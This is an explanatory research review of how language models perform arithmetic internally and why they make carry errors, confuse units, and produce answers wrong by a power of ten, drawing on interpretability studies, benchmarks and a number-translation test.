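The circle that repeats every 10 works like a clock face with ten hours, on which 7, 17 and 27 share a position. Moving forward 5 hours from 7 leads to 2, the last digit of 27 + 15. The circle that repeats every 100 gives the whole answer, 42.

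The circles seem to make up for the line's lack of precision. When the researchers added numbers using only the best-fitting line in GPT-J, an open model from 2021, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right. GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

When GPT-J adds two numbers, attention heads first copy them to the last token of the question. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build a representation of the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle layers use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate that step. Their evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, which probably uses a modified version of this method.

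GPT-J got 19.5% of the sums wrong. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the units produced a carry, so missed carries probably don't explain them. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the last step, in which the circle that repeats every 10 also favours wrong answers with the right last digit.

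A tens digit that is off by one therefore doesn't by itself show that a model missed a carry. The test that Bie and colleagues used is safer because it also requires the neighbouring column to add up to 9 or 10.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found that models use largely different groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. Llama 3 8B does this even though it writes 578 as a single token and could in principle treat the number as a whole. When the researchers took the activity of the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 and inserted it into 347 + 231 = 578, only the last digit of the answer changed, giving 573.

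For addition in Llama 3 8B, the swap produced the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the success rates were between 15% and 33.5%.

The researchers then inserted the units activity from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units produce a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. If the units neurons also controlled the carry, the answer should have become 582. Instead, the model mostly shifted towards 572, which has the new units digit but no carry in the tens. Carries therefore seem to depend on some other part of the network.

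In their lookahead study, Baeumel and colleagues proposed that models anticipate carries by checking only the next column to the right. Their probes found little trace of the last digit when a model began its answer. Checking one column works for 147 + 293, where the tens give 4 + 9 = 13 and must carry. In 147 + 255, the tens give 4 + 5 = 9, so a model that checks only that column has to guess whether it carries, because that depends on the units.

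Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B had trouble with these sums, and also with sums where the tens digits added up to 9 and there was no carry, as in 256 + 142. Llama 3 8B had the same weakness when a six-digit answer took up two tokens, so larger tokens do not remove the problem.

The researchers calculated that this strategy would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. They reasoned that two digits can have 19 different sums, from 0 to 18, and that the model has to guess for only one of them:

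(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 19 = 0.974

Gemma's accuracy was 97.1% without an example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral's was 94.6% and 97.5%. These results are close to the calculated accuracy, but the calculation treats all 19 sums as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum and comes up 10% of the time, so the strategy should be right about 95% of the time. Three of the four results are better than that, which suggests that the models sometimes use information from beyond the next column.

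The strategy does explain why adding more numbers is harder. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, so the next column leaves it uncertain much more often. The researchers calculated that accuracy on the first digit should fall to 88%. As they added more numbers, the accuracy of Mistral and Gemma fell roughly as predicted.

**Noisy carries.** Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a more gradual explanation. They propose that a model estimates each carry as a decimal and then rounds it down. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9 and the units to 12, so the exact value is:

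9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02

Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1. But if the model's estimate is slightly too low, say 0.98, it rounds down to 0 and the model writes 3 instead of 4. Errors should therefore be common when the exact value is close to a whole number and rare when it is about halfway between two.

Wen and colleagues found this pattern when Qwen3-4B added three 10-digit numbers. They assumed that the estimate contains random noise with a standard deviation of σ. If δ is the part of the exact value after the decimal point, the chance of an error is:

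Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is greater than z. The best fit had noise of σ = 0.05. With that much noise, a value of 1.02 would lead to an error about a third of the time and a value of 1.5 almost never. The formula fit the digits in the middle of a number well, but not those at the ends. The noise grew to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five. At 0.25, the model would make errors about 5% of the time even at the safest values.

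This account explains why close carries are difficult. When a model adds two numbers, a column total of 9 gives a value of at least 0.9 but less than 1, and a total of 10 gives a value of at least 1 but less than 1.1. Close carries are therefore exactly the cases where the value is within about 0.1 of 1, the point where the carry changes.

The lookahead and noise accounts predict different results for some of these cases. In 11 + 19, looking one column ahead is enough to see that 1 + 9 produces a carry, so the lookahead strategy should succeed. But the noise account predicts errors because the value is exactly 1.0. Bie and colleagues count both kinds of sum as close carries, so their totals don't show which account is better.

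Wen and colleagues also tried to repair wrong digits. They used probes to read the column total and the estimated carry from the model's activations, and changed any digit that did not fit these values. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a related test, 96.0% of digits were correct when they supplied only the true carry, compared with 90.5% when they supplied only the true column total. The model therefore seems to be better at adding up a column than at estimating what carries into it.

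### How the accounts fit together

| Account | Study | Models | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Four basic operations, one-token answers |
| Circles | Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Digit circuits | Baeumel and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Three-digit addition and subtraction |
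| Short lookahead | Baeumel and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Llama 3 8B | Sums of 2 to 11 three-digit numbers, and of two six-digit numbers |
| Noisy carries | Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 4B | Sums of three or more long numbers |

In all of these studies, the model combines partial information about the answer, such as its approximate size or last digit. None found a model that adds columns from right to left as children do.

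The rules and the circles may be two descriptions of the same thing. Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models can't explain the difference in their findings. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 4 follows a simple rule, and it also marks one position on the ten-hour clock. The digit-circuit study offers similar evidence from a small sample of neurons that the researchers inspected by hand, in which one for answers from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit and one for even answers belonged to the units circuit.

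The studies agree less about carries. The lookahead and noise studies both trace most errors to carries, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign of this in GPT-J. They tested only sums of numbers with at most two digits, so no carry had to pass through many columns.

A carry is much easier to read from a model's activations than to change. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of its training. Probes could identify the carries. Dalton then tried to switch a carry from 0 to 1, or the reverse, in 64 pairs of problems where this should have changed only one digit. One method produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of cases in the final version and 1.6% in an earlier one. A simpler method, which copied activations from one problem to another, never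 worked.

Wen and colleagues changed a digit from 4 to 5 and back by pushing the activations toward a higher or lower carry. But they did this in the final layer, where the model has almost settled on its next token, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the model worked out the carry. Dalton notes that no study has yet found a mechanism that can change a digit and correctly update the resulting carry. The accounts above are therefore incomplete. They also come from much smaller models than Claude Opus 4.1 or GPT-5, so applying them to those models is an inference.

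Dalton also compared direct answers with answers that followed written steps. On problems where the final version finished both kinds of answer, writing steps raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. Steps did not significantly help the earlier versions. All three versions did better when given the final version's steps than when given steps from the earlier versions, so the quality of the steps seems to matter more than which version uses them.

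### Why products are harder

Multiplying two numbers requires more work in each column than adding them. For 123 × 456, the hundreds column alone combines three products:

1 × 6 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 4 = 28

Adding the 2 carried from the tens makes 30, so the hundreds digit of the answer is 0 and 3 carries to the thousands. The full answer is 56,088. But when a model adds two numbers, each column contains only two digits and never carries more than 1.

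*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested whether the noise account also works for products. It gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. Models were generally less accurate when there were more carries, but Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit numbers did not cluster where the estimated carry was close to a whole number. The formula from addition fitted those errors worse than a flat line. One likely reason is that carries can be much larger in multiplication than in addition. In 99 × 99, for example, the tens column carries 17.

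Qwen3.5-2B made a different kind of mistake. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one in 92.7% of 3,542 cases. Random wrong digits would match in about 44% of cases. The model seems to determine the digit's parity more reliably than its exact value.

Bolton and colleagues connect this to the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found, one of which separates odd numbers from even ones. That circle can't be the whole explanation, because whether a product is odd or even determines only whether its last digit is odd or even. The last digit and the remainder after dividing the product by 4 would together determine whether the tens digit is odd or even, but nobody has shown that the model uses them.

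The pattern was weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B (69.5%) and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (67.9%), and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. The last two got fewer than 30% of the products right, so they may have been too inaccurate for the pattern to show.

In the longest products, wrong digits near the front were usually off by one, which looks more like a carry error. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers differed from the correct product by an average of 1.1%, or a log error of about 0.005. A rough estimate would not reveal a mistake that small.

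Researchers have proposed competing explanations for why multiplication is hard for models to learn. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) attributes the difficulty to training. A digit in the middle of a product depends on digits spread across both numbers, and standard training does not lead a model to learn these distant connections. A model did learn them when trained with implicit chain of thought, which starts with written steps and gradually removes them.

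*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the problem to how models receive numbers. When numbers are written as a single line of text, the digits that long multiplication combines are far apart. If the products of individual digits are arranged in a grid instead, each step needs only nearby cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do the multiplication. This strongly supports the view that multiplication itself is simple, but it does not show how to improve a model that has to read ordinary text, because the network was built for one task.

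Newer models are much better at products. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test on a personal website, uses seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In an update on 15 June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each answered correctly in all 35 attempts. Qwen 3.7 Plus was right in 34, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 30 and Amazon Nova 2 Lite in 10.

A perfect score on 35 attempts is compatible with an error rate of up to about 8%. The test also contains no additions, so it does not show how these models would do on 100-digit sums. The improvement on the hardest product is uncertain too. No model solved it in May 2025, but the programming language used for the test had rounded the expected answer, so a correct response may have been marked wrong.

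## Why do models confuse units?

Models seem to confuse units partly because they use a number and its unit as separate clues instead of combining them into a single magnitude. Large models have often learned the conversion factor they need but fail to apply it when they answer directly. Most of the evidence comes from open models released in 2024 and 2025, many of them small.

Some tests of other models found very few unit errors. Experts who read wrong answers to Gull and colleagues' engineering problems found almost none, and in *CMPhysBench* (2025), a test of condensed-matter physics, unit errors made up less than 2% of mistakes. Both counts may be too low. The engineering experts labelled each answer only with its most fundamental error, so they did not count a skipped conversion if the model had also set up the problem wrongly. *CMPhysBench* has a separate category for misused notation,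 which can also include misused units.

### What a model has to combine

To work with a quantity such as 1.2 m, a model has to read the number, know the scale of the unit and multiply the two. Converting between units always requires the exact factor, but a model can often compare two quantities without multiplying. For example, 5 km must be longer than 3 cm because both the number and the unit are larger.

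Early language models linked numbers and units poorly. *Masked Measurement Prediction* (Spokoyny, Jin and colleagues, 2021) removed measurements from Wikipedia sentences and had models fill them in. With only a small output layer added, RoBERTa, a language model of the time, had an average absolute log error of 1.37, equivalent to being off by a factor of 23. Training the whole model on the task reduced this to a factor of about 3.4. The best version, when told the correct unit, was off by a factor of 2.5. The unit helps because it narrows down what the number measures, such as whether a number describing a climb is a distance in feet or a duration in hours.

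### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The models were versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The questions covered metric and imperial units of length and mass, with numbers from 0.001 to 10,000.

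The researchers measured how close each comparison was with what they call the quantity margin:

margin = log₁₀(r₁) − log₁₀(r₂) + log₁₀(s₁) − log₁₀(s₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, and s₁ and s₂ are the scales of their units. If the margin is positive, the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with the metre as the base unit, the scales are 0.01 and 1:

2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04

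The margin is slightly negative, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. The margin is calculated in the same way as the log error, with the second quantity in place of the true value.

Accuracy fell sharply as the two quantities got closer in size. In one breakdown of the results, the answers were right almost every time when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other. When the two were within a factor of about 1.6 (a margin of less than 0.2), accuracy was 79% if the second quantity was larger and 75% if the first was. Guessing would give 50%. All seven models showed this pattern, and they generally did worse when a question mixed metric and imperial units.

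To explain the errors, Sasaki and colleagues split the margin into a number part and a unit part. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number part is about +1.96 and the unit part is −2. The number part favours 110 cm and the unit part favours 1.2 m, so they almost cancel. For 5 km and 3 cm, both parts favour 5 km.

The researchers then fitted simple statistical models to predict the language models' preferences from different sets of clues. They measured a preference by how much more probable one answer was than the other. The table gives R², the share of the variation in preferences that the clues explain, for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

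| Clues | All pairs | Close pairs (margin within 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Number and unit differences, in coarse steps | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| Size of each quantity on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Quantity margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |

If the model converted both quantities to a common scale and compared them, the margin between them should predict its preferences well. It does so fairly well across all pairs, many of which are easy to compare. But for close pairs, the margin explains almost none of the variation in preferences, while the separate clues explain about three-quarters of it. This resembles the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found in arithmetic, though with only two main clues.

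One objection is that the margin varies too little among close pairs for a simple linear formula based on it to explain much. Sasaki and colleagues therefore repeated the test with small neural networks, which can fit more complicated relationships. The margin then explained 36% of the variation for close pairs, and the number and unit differences explained 74%, a smaller gap than with the linear formula.

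Pairs that share a unit may also account for part of the good fit. Different metric units in this test differ by a factor of at least ten, so in a close pair with two units, the larger number always comes with the smaller unit. Knowing which number and which unit is larger is therefore enough to answer a close pair correctly only when the units are the same. The separate clues may predict preferences well partly because they distinguish easy pairs with one unit from hard pairs with two. But a model that converted to a common scale unreliably would also find pairs with one unit easier.

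The fit was much worse for close pairs that mixed metric and imperial lengths. Predictions based only on which number and which unit was larger had an R² of −0.06, slightly worse than always predicting the average. One likely reason is that some of these units are almost the same size. A metre is only 9% longer than a yard, so knowing which unit is longer doesn't help much in judging which quantity is larger.

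The researchers also tested whether the two clues affect the answer. As in the studies of addition, they swapped in activations from another question, but only the part that corresponds to a chosen variable. For example, they could take the number difference from "5 cm or 50 cm" (−1) and the unit difference from "2 km or 3 m" (+3). The total is +2, so the model should choose the first quantity, whatever the original question was.

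In a version of the test that used the same examples for every account, Qwen3-4B-Base gave the predicted answer 89.1% of the time when the researchers replaced the number and unit differences, and 80.8% of the time when they replaced the sizes of the two quantities on a common scale. Replacing randomly chosen parts of the activations gave about 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

These results favour separate clues over conversion, but they don't rule conversion out. A success rate of 80.8% suggests the model also has some information about the quantities on a common scale, and Sasaki and colleagues accept that a model may use both methods.

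The findings also apply only to short, direct answers. In some answers the researchers looked at, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a model that writes out its reasoning, often converted units explicitly. For example, it changed 4.597 cm to 45.97 mm before comparing it with 46.431 mm. The study also didn't test models with more than 32 billion parameters, which may compare quantities differently.

### Answers in less common units

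Conversions are harder than comparisons because an approximate sense of size isn't enough. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models for GDP per person in 112 currencies, food prices by ten units of weight, and distances between cities in ten units of length. Three of the models, from the Llama and Qwen families, had at least 70 billion parameters, and the other four had between 7 and 32 billion.

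When the question did not specify a unit, the models usually chose the one people normally use for that fact. They gave GDP in US dollars 80% of the time and in the local currency 17% of the time. They always used kilometres for distances in Germany, Russia, China and Japan, and used miles for distances in the United States 73% of the time.

Bui and colleagues then told the models which unit to use. Their score is 100 minus the average percentage error, with each error capped at 100%. The models' default unit gave the best score in 28 of 35 combinations of model and dataset. For GDP, the average score was 63 in US dollars, 53 in euros and about 1 in Uzbek som or Sudanese pounds. Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 on food prices per kilogram and 29 on the same prices per pound. Asking in the language that goes with the unit did not solve the problem. With questions in Korean, Llama 3.3 70B scored 38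 points lower in Korean won than in dollars.

These scores depend on the exchange rate as well as on how familiar the unit is. If a model gives the correct figure for a country's GDP in dollars but labels it as euros, the answer is about 18% too high, because a dollar was worth about 0.85 euros in 2021. The same mistake with Uzbek som, at more than 10,000 to the dollar, makes the answer almost 100% too low. The models could therefore skip the conversion equally often in both currencies and still get very different scores.

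The results for American food prices suggest that similarity in size between units matters. The models scored 62 when they gave prices per funt, an obsolete Russian unit, and 57 when they gave them per kilogram. A funt is about 10% lighter than a pound, so a price per pound is nearly right as a price per funt. But similar size can't be the whole explanation, because the models scored only 37 with the troy pound, a unit for precious metals that is 18% lighter than an ordinary pound.

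To give a country's GDP in an unusual currency, a model has to recall the figure in dollars, recall the exchange rate and multiply. Bui and colleagues tested whether models could do this if they wrote a short explanation before the answer. The table shows how far the three large models' average scores in other units were above or below their scores in the default unit. The last column is the extra cost of the explanation, estimated from one provider's prices for Llama 3.3 70B.

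| Default unit | Direct answer | With explanation | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | −72% | +1% | 302% |
| Kilogram | −59% | −8% | 206% |
| Pound | −29% | −9% | 187% |
| Kilometre | −58% | −4% | 210% |
| Mile | −73% | −8% | 185% |

Explanations removed most of the loss for large models. Asking for the dollar figure, the exchange rate and the conversion in three separate questions also reduced the loss for currencies, to 0.1%. So the large models must have known both the figure and the rate well enough, but failed to combine them when answering directly.

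The four smaller models recovered less. An explanation reduced their loss from 77% to 44% for currencies but made almost no difference for American food prices. They may have lacked some exchange rates or multiplied incorrectly, and the averages do not show which.

The extra cost falls on people who use less common units. In the researchers' example, getting a correct GDP figure in Eritrean nakfa can cost up to four times as much as getting it in dollars. The cost per question is still small, because a direct answer is a single number. The difference in cost between units would also be smaller for models that always write out their reasoning.

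### Three causes of unit errors

A wrong unit in an answer can have at least three causes, and each needs a different remedy. The table uses the earlier example of a creatinine level of 134 micromoles per litre (µmol/L) in a patient's notes, which is 1.52 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) after dividing by 88.4.

| Cause | What the model does | Value it uses | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown factor | Divides by 100 instead of 88.4 | 1.34 | Supplying the factor |
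| Known factor not applied | Puts the original number into the formula | 134 | Writing out the conversion |
| Unit misread in the source | Reads the level as 134 mg/dL | 134 | Checking the notes again |

Skipping a conversion and misreading a unit can produce the same answer, so we need to see the model's working or ask it a further question to tell which happened. If the model can correctly state the unit used in the notes, and can convert 134 µmol/L when asked to do only that, it probably skipped the conversion.

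For everyday units, not knowing the conversion factor seems to be a minor cause of errors. *NUMCoT* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested older models on conversions such as 856 grams to milligrams. On the English questions, ChatGPT was right 48.0% of the time when it answered directly, 77.3% when the prompt also included "Let's think step by step," and 79.7% when it was given worked examples. Adding the conversion factors to those examples did not help (76.0%), so ChatGPT apparently knew most of them already.

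Xu and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on problems from ancient Chinese mathematics books, which use units that are rare today. Supplying the conversion factors raised its accuracy only from 5.5% to 8.0%, because the model also misread numbers written in words and made mistakes with fractions.

In medicine, a model may be able to convert units but not identify which unit a formula needs. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the right formula for each question, its unit-conversion errors fell from 204 to 107. Letting it write code without the formula reduced them only to 181. Roughly half of the errors therefore seem to have come from lacking the formula or its units.

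**A model may have the conversion factor and still not apply it.** The large models in the currency test made this mistake, and newer models make it too. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) used Claude models to collect experimental limits on dark matter from physics papers. For one paper, Claude Fable 5 had to convert a decay rate into a measure of how strongly a particle interacts with light. It stated the equation but left the values unconverted when it followed a fixed series of steps, and it converted them when it could choose its own steps and run code.

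A model can also apply the right factor twice, such as by changing 3 km to 3,000 m and then multiplying by 1,000 again. In an earlier version of Yuan and Ramanathan's system, the model converted values as it read them from graphs. It sometimes converted them twice or not at all, which put otherwise correct readings off by about eight powers of ten. In the current version, the model copies the values exactly as plotted, and fixed code converts them.

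Asking a model to check its work may catch some skipped conversions. When Wang and colleagues had Llama criticise and revise its own answers without new information, its unit errors fell from 204 to 46. But the number of answers with missing values more than doubled, so some answers may never have reached a step that needed a conversion.

In the metric system, skipping a conversion usually makes the answer wrong by an exact power of ten, as in Atta-Duncan's board problem. If the skipped conversion comes early in a calculation, some models carry the wrong value through to the end, as *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) found by planting unit errors in models' reasoning.

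Models can misread a unit in the source. Yuan and Ramanathan give the example of a model that reads a particle mass in millionths of an electronvolt but labels it as electronvolts, making it a million times too large. Their system looks for such errors by checking whether each value is physically possible. This works for very large errors, but it would not catch a patient's weight of 70 kg recorded as 70 pounds, because both are possible weights.

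Sometimes the source gives no unit. *Advice for Diabetes Self-Management by ChatGPT Models* (2025) reports how ChatGPT models answered the question "My blood sugar is 25, what should I do?" In mg/dL, the usual unit in the United States, 25 is dangerously low. In millimoles per litre, which many other countries use, it is dangerously high, equal to about 450 mg/dL. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini all gave advice without asking which unit the person meant, and they disagreed about whether the level was too low or too high. The two emergencies need opposite treatment. Neither rereading the question nor converting the number can show which one the person has, so the model has to ask.

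## Where do answers wrong by a power of ten come from?

Answers wrong by an exact power of ten come from at least four kinds of mistake. A model may report a number of centimetres as metres, overlook a note such as "in millions" above a table, mistranslate a number word from a language that groups digits differently, or misjudge the place value of digits after a decimal point. Researchers have measured the unit and translation mistakes across many problems, but for financial tables they have mostly published single examples. The best-known decimal mistake comes from models of 2024 and 2025.

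### Centimetres reported as metres

The carpenter whose boards came to 3,630 metres is one of 3,600 short problems in Atta-Duncan's benchmark, published in September 2026. A program generated the problems from six templates and calculated the exact answers. It then rewrote some of them in equivalent forms, using fractions for decimals, decimals for percentages, words for digits, scientific notation for large numbers, and smaller units for larger ones. It produced 1,000 rewritten problems of each kind. The right answer stays the same, so a drop in accuracy should come from how the numbers are written.

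The unit version of each problem gives quantities in a smaller unit but still asks for the answer in the larger one. Atta-Duncan tested four open models, one of them at two levels of compression. The Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, got at least 99.7% of these problems right, and GPT-OSS-20B got 97.1%. Mistral Small 4 got 69.9%, compared with 98.0% on the same problems in their original units.

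Of Mistral's 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. Nearly all of these came from two of the four templates that had a unit version.

| Template | Problems | Correct | Wrong by a power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined volume | 200 | 98.0% | 0 |
| Difference between distances | 200 | 93.5% | 12 |
| Repeated length (such as the boards) | 300 | 44.3% | 158 |
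| Fraction of a capacity | 300 | 61.0% | 95 |

The overall score of 69.9% therefore depends heavily on the mix of problems. If the test had contained only combined volumes, Mistral's score would have been almost perfect. Its success on those problems suggests that it could convert units of volume, but often failed to do so when it had to take a fraction of a capacity.

Some of these errors may arise because the model doesn't write out the conversion. Mistral's median answer to a unit problem was 11 tokens long, about the same as for the original problems, so its answers were usually too short to include a conversion. The Qwen models wrote between 168 and 205 tokens, although Atta-Duncan had switched off the reasoning mode of both families. This fits Bui and colleagues' finding that large models convert much better when they explain their answer first. But the models differ in many other ways,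 and a line of working wasn't enough for Mistral to get the carpenter's boards right.

Skipped conversions explain some errors better than others. Skipping a conversion from centimetres to metres makes an answer 100 times too large, and skipping one from millilitres to litres makes it 1,000 times too large. An error of a factor of 10 requires a unit such as the decimetre, or a conversion with the wrong factor. Skipping a conversion to a larger unit always makes the answer too large, but the published counts don't separate answers that were too large from those that were too small. Atta-Duncan says only that the pattern is consistent with skipped conversions.

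### Correct answers in the wrong notation

Mistral's worst score in the benchmark was an initial 0.5% on the 1,000 problems with scientific notation. The score was due to the same marking fault that had lost GPT-OSS-20B almost all its marks, not to Mistral's arithmetic. The prompt had not told the models which notation to use.

Mistral's score rose to 99.6% after Atta-Duncan rewrote answers such as 1.494 × 10⁴ as 1.494e4, which the program could read. Its score on converted units stayed at 69.9% because the program could already read those answers, and the errors were Mistral's own.

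Mistral therefore had a problem only with unit conversion, which the original scores had misleadingly shown as moderate beside a severe problem with scientific notation. Across all five test runs, only two of the 5,000 answers to problems with scientific notation were wrong by a power of ten. Most of Qwen3.5-9B's remaining failures on these problems were answers cut off at the length limit.

A less strict program could have stopped reading at the multiplication sign, taken 1.494 × 10⁴ litres as 1.494 litres, and recorded an answer 10,000 times too small. Anyone who finds many magnitude errors in a test should check some raw answers before blaming the model.

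### "In millions" and other scales in company accounts

Company accounts often state the scale for all the numbers in a table only once, at the top or in a note. *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (Xiong, Ghezavat and Hirpara, 2026) describes a system that uses GPT-4o-mini to answer questions about US company reports. In one example, the model found the right revenue figure in a passage marked "in millions" but left out "millions" in its answer. A second component that judged the answer flagged the error, and the model's next answer was correct.

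Xiong and colleagues say that this answer was off by a factor of 1,000, but a figure in millions read as plain dollars is a million times too small. Confusing thousands with millions would make an answer wrong by a factor of 1,000. Their example uses placeholders instead of real figures, and they do not say how often the mistake occurred.

The system checked that every number in an answer also appeared in the source, which can make this mistake harder to catch. Suppose a table in millions gives revenue as 4,200. The wrong answer "$4,200" passes the check because its digits match, while the correct answer "$4.2 billion" fails. Xiong and colleagues saw the check reject a correct answer, "$394.3 billion", because the source had "$394,300 million". They suggest converting both numbers to the same scale before comparing them. That would also catch the missing millions if the program reads the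 note at the top of the table.

A model can also read the scale correctly and then shift the decimal point when converting to another scale. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on the full accounts of Chinese companies in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* They asked one model of about 35 billion parameters for three figures in units of 10,000 yuan, a common unit in Chinese accounts.

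| Figure for 2022 | Correct | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Working capital | −19,368.16 | −1,936.82 |
| Retained earnings | 75,991.92 | 7,599.19 |
| Total invested capital | 274,889.00 | 27,494.20 |

The model seems to have divided by 100,000 instead of 10,000. All three figures are too small by the same factor, so it probably chose the wrong divisor once rather than making three separate errors. It added "10k" to the name of each figure, so the mistake was not about which unit to use.

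The third figure contains another error as well. Moving its decimal point back gives 274,942, which is still about 0.02% too high.

Rounding makes such errors easy to miss in an automatic count. Ten times −1,936.82 is −19,368.20, not −19,368.16, so a test that accepts only exact powers of ten would miss the shift. Atta-Duncan could use an exact test because the benchmark's answers were exact fractions. For rounded figures, a better test would accept any log error within, say, 0.001 of a nonzero whole number. All three figures in the table would count as magnitude errors under that rule, but the creatinine mistake, with a log error of 1.95, would not.

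Tong and colleagues present the decimal shift as a typical weakness of smaller models, but they give only this one example and don't count how often it happens. The count can't be worked out from their scores either, because a table with several figures is marked correct only if every figure is right. A table with one misplaced decimal point therefore gets the same score as a table in which every figure is wrong.

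The researchers chose five examples of the larger models' failures to publish, and none was a decimal shift. In one, the model divided by end-of-period assets instead of average assets, and in another it left out part of the formula. Scores also depended heavily on whether the question included the formulas. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 70.7% of the tables right with them and 38.2% without them. Scale errors are therefore probably a small share of the errors in these accounts, as they were in the financial problems of Xie and colleagues, though they change a figure a great deal.

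### Number words that group digits by fours

English has a new word for every three additional zeros (thousand, million, billion), while Chinese has one for every four. 万 (wàn) means 10,000 and 亿 (yì) means 100 million. A translator therefore has to change the number as well as the word, dividing by 10 to go from 亿 to billions and by 100 to go from 万 to millions. For example, 1000亿 dollars is $100 billion.

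*Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a Chinese sentence containing four such amounts. The table shows how five models translated them, with the wrong amounts in bold.

| Translation | Revenue | Net profit | Total assets | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $100 billion | $50 million | $350 billion | $13.4 billion |
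| Llama 3.1 8B | **$10 billion** | $50 million | **$35 billion** | **$3.4 billion** |
| Llama 3.1 70B | $100 billion | **$500 million** | $350 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $100 billion | $50 million | **$3.5 trillion** | $13.4 billion |
| Qwen 72B | $100 billion | **$500 million** | $350 billion | $13.4 billion |
| TowerInstruct 7B | $100 billion | $50 million | **$35 billion** | **$1.34 billion** |

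Seven of the eight wrong amounts are off by a factor of ten, some too large and some too small. The eighth, $3.4 billion instead of $13.4 billion, is missing its first digit. Google Translate got all four amounts right, but its translation has an error that checking the numbers alone would not find. It leaves out the words "net profit", so it gives the company's revenue as both $100 billion and $50 million.

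The researchers then tested nine models on sentences from real business documents, with 693 large numbers to translate into Chinese and 197 into English. They write in the abstract that even Llama 3.1 8B can have error rates as high as 20% on such numbers. In the detailed results, its error rate is 25.7% into Chinese and 12.7% into English. The other models varied widely. GLM-4-9B had error rates of 5.1% into Chinese and 1.1% into English, and Mistral-7B had 55.5% and 42.2%.

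On average, the nine models mistranslated about a fifth of these large numbers, which they had to convert, but only about 1% of ordinary decimals such as 3.525, which they could copy. These error rates include every kind of mistake, and the researchers do not report how many translations were off by a power of ten.

Explaining the rules to a model helped only a little. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's error rate with three remedies.

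| Method | Into Chinese | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 25.7% | 12.7% |
| Conversion rules in the prompt | 23.2% | 10.3% |
| Translating step by step | 19.3% | 9.2% |
| Correction by a program | 4.4% | 3.7% |

Llama's translation of 1000亿 was ten times too small. When the prompt included the rule that 1 billion is 10亿, Llama answered $1 trillion, which is ten times too large. When it worked step by step, it wrote the amount correctly in digits and wrongly labelled it "1 billion USD" in brackets, but then gave the correct $100 billion in the translation. The step-by-step working was therefore not a reliable record of how it reached its answer.

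In the last method, the model only had to list each number in the original next to its translation. A program converted both to digits and replaced the translated number if the two differed. This worked much better because the model no longer had to do the conversion.

All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the error rates are weak evidence about newer ones. The test also covers only Chinese and English, and other language pairs can cause different errors. The German word *Billion*, for example, means a million million, so a translator who leaves it unchanged in English makes the number 1,000 times too small.

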